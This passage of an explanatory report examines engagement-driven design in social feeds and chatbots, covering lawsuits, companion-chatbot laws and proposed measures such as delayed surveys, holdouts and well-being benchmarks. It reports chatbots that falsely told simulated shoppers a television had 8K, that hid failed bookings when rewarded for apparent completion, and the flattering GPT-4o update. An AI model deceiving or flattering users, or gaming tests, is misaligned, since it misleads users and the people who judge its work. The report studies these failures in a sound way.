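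These demands cover adults as well as teenagers, and they include the two features that Meta's settlement didn't change. The law allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For a company of Meta's size, that would be about $12 billion for a single decision, nearly as much as Meta will pay the American states over a decade. But a preliminary finding can still change or end in a negotiated promise, so it doesn't yet show that Europe can make a platform give up engagement ranking.

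### Lawsuits against chatbot companies

Section 230 gives chatbot companies less protection than it gives social media companies because it covers information that someone else provides, and a chatbot writes its own replies. Chatbot companies have relied more on the First Amendment. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of the app's characters, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage and let claims about the app's design continue. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the design had caused the deaths.

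By then, Character.AI had already stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. It made the change in 2025, about a year after Garcia's suit. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) quotes the company calling the step "extraordinary". Meta took five years to make private accounts the default for all teenagers after its researchers recommended them. The comparison is loose because Character.AI was a small company facing several bereaved families and considerable attention from lawmakers. But it fits the view that companies move faster when they can't count on having a lawsuit dismissed.

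Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) links the filing to the lawsuits, but the company also cited high costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing in which the company described its user base as "large and engaged" but said it could not bring in enough cash to support the business in its present form. Heavy use would lead to this result if each hour of chat costs more to compute than it earns.

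Bankruptcy also weakens the law as a deterrent, because people who win a suit against an insolvent company may collect little. In Character.AI's bankruptcy, the states have focused on what happens to the product and its data. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they told the court that any buyer must deal with unresolved safety and privacy problems, and put the app's audience at more than 20 million monthly users. According to the Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *Tennessee Attorney General Fights to Protect Children and Consumers in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states warned in their filing that companion chatbots can foster emotional dependence and that the company holds private conversations and mental health disclosures. By November, 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the planned sale of this data, which includes the intimate chats that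 once kept people coming back and are now an asset to a buyer.

OpenAI faces more suits than Character.AI did and has far more money to fight them. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They say ChatGPT's memory, humanlike empathy and constant agreement were design choices that made their son depend on it. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix reported that those states accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children.

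No court has yet decided these claims. The states will find it easier to prove what OpenAI said about safety than to prove that it tuned ChatGPT for dependence, because a statement can be misleading whatever the company's engineers intended. The suits could still produce better evidence on tuning. The social media cases revealed Meta's test results and internal targets, and these suits could reveal the return rates that OpenAI compared before it released the flattering GPT-4o update.

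### Rules for companion chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York requires companies to remind users every three hours that the companion is not human.

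A reminder after three hours will reach few people, because more than 90% of the companion users in the survey mentioned earlier kept their sessions under an hour. Someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes every night may depend on it heavily and never see the reminder. By contrast, Meta must interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes under its consent judgment.

An early version of the California bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that passage before the bill became law. Its wording was broad enough to cause problems, because it could also have applied to a language tutor that encourages students to practice every day.

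Washington State's narrower 2026 law on companion chatbots, due to take effect in January 2027, requires companies to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors. Examples include excessive praise meant to prolong use and pretended distress when a user wants to leave. These describe several of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested, such as begging the user to stay. But the reply that kept people longest in that experiment promised one more piece of information. That is neither praise nor distress, and a company could plausibly call it helpful.

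The Washington law applies to what a chatbot says to children. None of these laws stops a company from choosing between two versions of a chatbot based on how many adults come back the next day.

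## Measures proposed to replace engagement

Many proposals would have companies choose between versions of a product using non-engagement signals instead of return visits. These signals, such as survey answers and quality ratings, give information about a product's value without measuring how much people use it. Social media companies have used such signals to rank their feeds for years, usually alongside engagement. Most of the proposals for chatbots are recent and largely untested.

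Much of the public knowledge about feeds comes from a one-day workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the participants' conclusions and adds public evidence where it exists. Participants often described results without naming the company or giving numbers, so the published tests deserve more weight.

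### Predicted survey answers

A platform can ask a small random sample of users about a single post, for instance whether it was worth their time. Too few people answer to rank everyone's feed this way, so engineers train a model to predict what each reader would have said about each post, just as they predict likes. They then add the prediction to the formula:

ranking score = engagement score + weight × probability that the reader would call the post worth their time

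In the invented feed at the start, a post sneering at cyclists scored 0.48 and ranked above advice on fixing a tap, which scored 0.25. Suppose the reader has a 70% chance of saying the advice was worth their time and a 20% chance of saying so about the sneering post. If the ranking multiplies each chance by a weight and adds the result to the post's score, any weight above 0.46 puts the advice on top.

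Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used predictions of this kind. The predictions are rough, typically correlating at about 0.2 with people's real answers. If half of all posts earned a "yes" and the model sorted them into a better and a worse half, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that 60% of posts in the better half earned a "yes", compared with 40% in the worse half. That can improve a feed on average, but the model will often be wrong about a particular post.

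In 2020 Facebook tested ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to the "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

Surveys are harder to use than clicks because companies have to design them, interrupt people and cope with inconsistent answers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* concludes that few companies use surveys directly to rank posts, but it describes two that have found practical uses for them. Pinterest asks people whether its recommendations are inspiring and relevant, and uses the answers to judge new models before launch. The dating app Hinge asks users whether they met their match in person and how the date went.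 Their answers reflect what they wanted from the app much better than the number of profiles they viewed does.

The simplest way to game a survey is to ask a question that is easy to score well on. Participants in the workshop said that people rarely give less than four out of five, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube once tried to spread the answers out by offering choices from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", but a company that wanted good results could offer choices that keep most answers near the top. Even honest answers can favor posts that are bad for other people. Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by users' stated preferences left attacks on political opponents about as common as before.

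### Quality ratings

A quality rating gives a post the same score for every reader. The rating may come from paid raters who follow written guidelines or from a model trained on their ratings. For example, LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice, and YouTube predicts whether a video is sensationalist. The company then raises or lowers a post's ranking score according to its rating.

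Two tests suggest that ranking by quality can reduce use at first and increase it later. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse, removing many of the quality ratings from some users' feeds. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

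A company that judged either change by a two-week test would have made the wrong choice even by its own commercial standards. Both results are encouraging, but they mostly concern content that few people would defend, such as clickbait and pages built to show ads, so they don't show that a company could demote angry political posts without people using its product less. Companies also have more reason to publicize tests in which improving quality helped their business than tests in which it didn't.

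People can agree that a page full of ads is bad and still disagree about what counts as good journalism, so whoever writes the raters' guidelines has a great deal of influence. Publishers will also learn to imitate whatever the guidelines reward. For example, a dishonest site can name sources if raters look for them.

### Controls that users set themselves

Buttons such as "not interested" and settings that block a topic let people say directly what they want. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by experts convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describes explicit choices as the most reliable evidence of what users want in the long run. This evidence is usually missing, because on most platforms only a few percent of people use any control other than following accounts.

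Companies can get more people to use a control by making it easier to find, which increased use as much as tenfold on one platform. Changing the default can have an even larger effect. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35% left them hidden when Instagram hid them by default.

Feedback buttons can improve everyone's feed even when they are rarely used. Facebook used clicks that hid posts or signaled dislike to train a model to predict which posts each reader would dislike. When it added these predictions to its ranking, its "worth your time" measure rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory posts became 8% to 10% less common.

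Organized groups can abuse the same buttons by coordinating to report opponents' posts. Platforms have responded by capping how much such signals count. Companies can also offer controls that do very little. Moehring and colleagues cite research in which user controls often had little or no effect on what people saw. Counting how many people used a control would not reveal this, so an outsider would have to use the control and check whether the feed changed.

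### Bridging

Bridging favors posts that people who usually disagree both approve of. A simple version scores a post by its approval rate in whichever group likes it less. Suppose 1,000 people on the left and 1,000 on the right see each of two invented posts:

| Post | Likes from the left | Likes from the right | Total likes | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a politician | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
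| Report on a new bridge | 450 | 450 | 900 | 45% |

Ranking by likes puts the attack first, and ranking by the bridging score puts the report first.

The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users add context to misleading posts. The system identifies the disagreement that most divides raters, then favors notes with support on both sides of it. Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that people rated such notes as more helpful and that they were better at correcting false information. A Facebook study found that comments with politically diverse support tended to be more respectful. Sparkable, a small nonprofit platform, ranks posts by the ratings of people who have disagreed before.

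Choosing a few good notes or comments is easier than filling a whole feed. In the large trial by Stray and colleagues, the algorithm closest to bridging lowered the time people spent on X without clearly reducing hostility between the parties. A platform might do better by choosing from everything its users write instead of from a prepared collection.

Bridging also favors posts that neither side objects to, so a pleasant photograph of a dog will score well and a true statement that one side refuses to accept will score badly. Someone could cheat by creating accounts that behave like members of the other side for a few months, then using them to approve the posts they want to promote.

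### Holding some users back for a year

All these signals can go into a ranking formula. A holdout group instead tests whether a company's changes are good for users in total. The company leaves a randomly chosen group on the old version of its product while everyone else receives the updates, and later compares the two groups:

effect of a year's changes = average result with the changes − average result without them

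A holdout group, which doesn't receive the changes a team launches, can expose mistakes that short tests hide. Suppose a team tests 200 changes that make no real difference. Chance alone will make about five of them look clearly better. The team will launch those and report five gains, but the holdout group will do just as well without them.

Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms start a new holdout every year, run it for at least 12 months and publish the results. The measures would include how many people still use the product, what experiences they report and whether they come to harm. Urgent safety fixes would also go to the holdout group, so nobody would have to wait a year for better protection against self-harm content.

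Meta and Twitter have published results from years-long holdouts that measured the effects of ads and personalized feeds. Such long tests are rare, and most platforms don't run holdouts for longer than a quarter. A holdout requires a company to keep old software running and withhold improvements from a group of users. Small platforms may not have enough users to spare.

A holdout also works poorly when it is used to measure something too broad. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its new Meaningful Social Interactions ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. Changes to ranking typically move such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. One platform advised at the workshop that "a narrow scope works". A platform can reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers and measure the result, but it is much harder to show that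 a change made them happier with their lives.

A holdout comparison can also miss harms because people in the holdout group still share the platform with everyone else. If a new formula leads publishers to write nastier posts, as Meta's researchers suspected in 2018, both groups will see those posts and the comparison will miss much of the harm. It would miss collective traps for the same reason.

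A company could cheat by no longer retraining the models behind the old version, which the holdout group sees. That group's feed would slowly get worse, and the new version would look good by comparison. Moehring and colleagues therefore want an independent auditor to inspect both versions every year.

### Tasks finished and time saved

Chatbots do many jobs that have a clear end, so a company can ask whether the job got done:

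completion rate = tasks finished / tasks started

time saved = time the task would have taken without the chatbot − time spent with it − time spent fixing its mistakes

Suppose someone would need 40 minutes to write a letter to their landlord. A chatbot produces a draft after five minutes of chat, and the person spends 15 minutes correcting it, so they save 20 minutes. If the draft cites a law that doesn't exist and dealing with the error takes another hour, they lose 40 minutes. Measuring when the chat ends would show 35 minutes saved in both cases.

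Neither number is easy to obtain. A company can use a second model to judge from conversations whether each task was finished, but the conversations don't show what happened after the person closed the app. The company can only guess how long a task would have taken without the chatbot unless it randomly assigns some people to work without it. Training on apparent completion could also teach a chatbot to claim success when a task has failed, as happened when Williams and colleagues rewarded chatbots for hiding failed bookings.

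Saving time is also the wrong goal for some uses of chatbots. A student who has a chatbot write a whole essay saves an evening but learns little from the assignment. Someone who wants to talk about a death in the family has no task to complete, so the completion rate would be a poor measure of how good the conversation was.

### Why a thumbs-up is a poor substitute

Ratings given during a chat are easy to collect in large numbers, even from conversations that have no clear end. But people can then only rate how they expect things to turn out, and the chatbot influences those expectations.

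Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger language model played the customers. The chatbot could see every feature of the three options on offer, while the customers had to ask about them. In the shopping version, the researchers scored each decision by what it was really worth:

- A customer who bought nothing scored 0.
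- A customer who bought something that lacked a required feature scored −1.
- A customer who bought something suitable scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price they paid.

If the cheapest suitable television cost $900 and the customer paid $1,200 for another suitable one, the score would be 0.75.

Training the chatbot on ratings that simulated customers gave immediately after talking to it made them more satisfied but made their decisions worse. The average score for shopping fell below zero, so customers would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the options had it, but the chatbot claimed that two of them did.

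The researchers then let the customers see a simulated result of their purchase before giving a rating. Satisfaction and the value of the decisions rose together, and the chatbot told customers that no television on offer had 8K. Raising false hopes could no longer improve its ratings. In a test with human participants, people also chose better and were more satisfied when they used the chatbot trained on these later ratings.

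OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, released after the company added a reward for thumbs-up clicks, fits this account. OpenAI still considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is a good reason to use ratings to find errors, but not to decide which of two pleasant replies is better. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, a 2026 paper on long-term feedback, adds that an immediate rating can mislead whenever a reply's consequences come later or depend on facts the user doesn't yet know.

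### How a delayed survey reverses the launch decision

In the hypothetical launch decision at the start, version B of a chatbot brought slightly more people back the next day, but a survey of 2,000 people per group was too small to show whether that version left users less satisfied.

Suppose the company now emails 200,000 people in each group a week after one of their conversations to ask whether it helped. One in ten people reply, which gives 20,000 replies per group. The company also has thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from 50,000 people in each group.

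| Measure | Version A | Version B | Typical difference due to chance | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned the next day | 40.0% | 40.4% | 0.1 points | B |
| Gave a thumbs-up | 80% | 82% | 0.2 points | B |
| Said a week later that it had helped | 70% | 68% | 0.5 points | A |

The company uses the delayed survey as a guardrail and blocks any version that clearly lowers the share of people who were helped. B's fall of two points is about four times the typical effect of chance, so the company does not launch B and gives up the 40,000 extra people it would have brought back the next day. This result depends on the size of the survey as well as its timing.

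Asking by email also matters, because a survey only inside the app would miss people who had stopped using it. Of every 100 people on version B, 68 were helped and 32 were not. If eight of those 32 had quit, the share helped in an in-app survey would be 68 of the remaining 92, or 74%, and B would look better than A. A company could make this error by accident or on purpose.

Asking people later doesn't help if they never discover the mistake. Someone whose chatbot took their side in a quarrel may still believe a week later that the advice was good, even though following it lost them a friend. In Liang and colleagues' shopping test, customers could see whether the television had the feature they wanted, but people can rarely check advice about relationships so clearly.

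### Training on what happens later

A guardrail can only reject a model after it has been trained. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should also train models on outcomes measured later, and offer at least one chatbot mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. They suggest asking volunteers about regret or progress toward their goals days or weeks after they use the chatbot.

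One example is a person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a romantic interest's behavior is a good sign. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. If the chatbot repeats it for weeks, the reassurance may keep the person from facing the truth, even though each reply would earn a good rating.

Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to train against this, at very different costs:

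1. The cheapest scores each reply for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone see another person's point of view.
2. A more expensive method trains a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and uses the prediction as a reward.
3. The most expensive compares whole conversations by their results and favors those that left people with fewer regrets.

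They also answer objections. Follow-up surveys are noisy and could become a form of surveillance, so they want companies to collect little data and only from volunteers. A chatbot that decides what is good for people could be paternalistic, so they want users to choose between a helper that follows orders, a partner to think with and a coach who challenges them, and to always be able to overrule it.

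Making the mode optional largely answers the worry about paternalism, but few people may choose it. Only a few percent of people typically use any given feed control, and those who most need a coach may be the least likely to choose one. Unless companies offer the choice prominently, the mode could end up like Instagram's optional safety tools, which almost nobody used.

### Reliance and time with other people

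A company could also track whether people come to depend on its chatbot in ways they regret. Raw use is a poor measure of this. Someone who has a chatbot write all their computer code may be perfectly happy never to learn how. A better question is how much people would like to use it:

unwanted use = actual hours − hours the person said in advance they wanted

This measure is based on the time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. A company could manipulate the result by asking people right after a good conversation, when they would probably give a higher number.

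Another possible measure is how much time users spend with other people. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used AI companions heavily, sought companionship from them, or confided in them tended to spend less time with others. An A/B test that asked people how much time they spent with others could show whether a new version of a chatbot reduces that time.

Changes in human contact would also be easier to detect than changes in well-being, because intensive use had a much larger link with human contact (0.17 standard deviations) than its indirect link with well-being (0.02). To have an 80% chance of detecting differences of these sizes between two groups, a company would need about 540 answers per group for human contact and 39,000 for well-being. A single launch would change use much less, so both measures would need more answers than this, but well-being would still need far more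 than human contact.

Companies would have to interpret the result carefully, because a person might be right to see less of a relative who makes them miserable. They could also easily confuse what a chatbot suggests with what its users then do. *INTIMA*, a 2025 test of companionship behavior, checks whether a chatbot suggests talking to a human, presents itself as better than human company, or tries to prolong the chat after answering. A developer could pass part of it by adding "maybe call a friend" to every reply, even if no user ever called one.

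### Well-being benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that anyone can run on several models. The largest one on well-being is described in MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. It covers 460 kinds of good behavior and 349 kinds of bad behavior. For each, a language model plays a user in six situations, half of them involving a teenager. Another model then reads the whole conversation and decides whether the behavior occurred:

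pass rate = (conversations with the good behavior, or without the bad one) / conversations tested

Testing ten chatbots this way produced 48,540 conversations. The chatbots showed the good behaviors in 68.7% of tests but avoided the bad ones in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning, often because they did the student's thinking. In emotional conversations, they avoided inviting further engagement only 1.7% of the time. Some of these invitations may have been kind, since a good friend might also ask whether someone wants to talk more. But a behavior this common is worth testing in an experiment like De Freitas and colleagues' study of goodbyes.

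Human experts agreed with the judging model in 80.5% of the assessments they checked and disagreed in 6.9%. Outside experts agreed much less with one another on some behaviors, which suggests that the definitions need work. The researchers also deliberately pressured the chatbots, so a pass rate does not estimate how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use.

Smaller benchmarks test particular weaknesses. HumaneBench tested 15 models with 800 prompts, and two thirds of the models turned harmful after a simple instruction to ignore people's interests, according to ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails*. This matters because companies that build apps on these models write their own instructions. The company Mpathic made a benchmark with 300 role plays about suicide risk, written by 50 clinicians, and a separate set about eating disorders. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with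 subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that models generally handled open talk of suicide better than indirect signs of an eating disorder, such as an obsession with discipline or fitness.

Benchmarks are good for catching known problems because companies can run them before launch, without losing users. A sycophancy test might have stopped OpenAI from releasing its April 2025 update. But developers can train their models to pass public tests, and none of these benchmarks measures what happens to real people. MIT Media Lab acknowledges that passing a test for supporting people's independence doesn't show that a chatbot makes anyone more independent.

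### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they use

OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. That amounts to task completion, but OpenAI's announcement gave no completion rate or method for calculating one. For sensitive conversations, the company worked with more than 90 physicians to write scoring guides that cover several turns of a chat. It also described an internal test of whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. That is a sensible question for staff to ask, but it can't settle a close decision between two versions.

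*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document Anthropic uses to train its models, states that Claude should not flatter people or encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in their interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". The aim is for Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and for people to leave a conversation feeling better off.

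These are clearer standards than a promise not to maximize time. A company could measure both by asking people a week later whether they felt better off and whether they were happy with how much they relied on Claude. But the passage includes no such measure, and "feeling better off" has the same weakness as other ratings, since flattery can also make people feel better. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may not always behave as the document describes, and it promises to be open about where they don't.

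Outsiders can check some of this by running benchmarks on both companies' models and reading the transcripts to see whether a new version flatters people more than the last. But they can't see which versions a company rejected, how much weight it gave return visits when deciding, or what users said in private surveys. Tests of a model also leave out parts of the finished product, such as stored memory, that can change how it behaves. Anthropic's promise not to run ads is much easier to verify than its promise about engagement.

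### Who does the measuring

Any of these numbers can be misleading if the company that benefits from a good result also chooses the question, collects the answers and decides what to publish. Several proposals would give outsiders a larger role.

One proposal is to publish what a product has to achieve before launch. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to disclose how they weight different signals and which measures they use to judge the teams that build their feeds. They consider it a warning sign if a team's goals cover only engagement. To protect trade secrets, companies could report which quarter of the range a weight falls into instead of the exact number. For chatbots, Anderson and colleagues want companies to state what each mode is designed to maximize, run the same tests after every major update and publish whether the model has become more flattering.

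A platform could easily disclose one set of goals to the public and judge its staff by another, so auditors would need access to the internal goals. The auditor in Meta's settlement mainly checks whether Meta follows the agreed rules. An auditor of launch decisions would need a list of every version a company tested, including those it rejected. Otherwise, the company could hide a safer version that had drawn fewer return visits.

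Governments have begun to require some disclosure. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes large platforms explain how their recommendation systems work. When Moehring and colleagues reviewed these explanations, only TikTok and Snap gave any information about their systems' weights, and no company named the measures it used to judge its teams. Minnesota passed a law in 2024 that requires platforms to disclose experiments on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects. In the United States, such laws can conflict with the First Amendment. A federal appeals court has found that California probably violated it by making platforms disclose how they moderate certain kinds of content.

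Researchers could find problems that neither a company nor its auditor thought to look for, but platforms have made this harder. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, and X raised the price of access to its data. The Digital Services Act gives researchers some rights to access public posts. Chatbot conversations are private, so companies would have to offer something else, such as totals from their A/B tests or a way for researchers to survey randomly chosen users who agree to take part.

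These measures will have little effect if managers still earn bonuses for growth. The Knight-Georgetown Institute finds that companies often tie employees' pay and promotions closely to engagement. Replacing that bonus with one for high survey scores would tempt managers to manipulate the survey. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports weakening the reward for engagement instead. A board could, for example, reduce an executive's growth bonus and pay it only if a year-long holdout comparison shows no clear rise in regret or unwanted use. Someone outside the executive's control would have to run it.

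Regulators can also survey users directly, which requires no data from the companies and allows comparisons between them. Britain and Australia already survey the public about bad experiences online. Regulators could run similar surveys of chatbot users, asking which product they use, whether its advice turned out well and whether they wish they used it less. The results could not show which design choice caused a problem, but a company would find it hard to dismiss a finding that its users reported far more regret than its rivals' users did.
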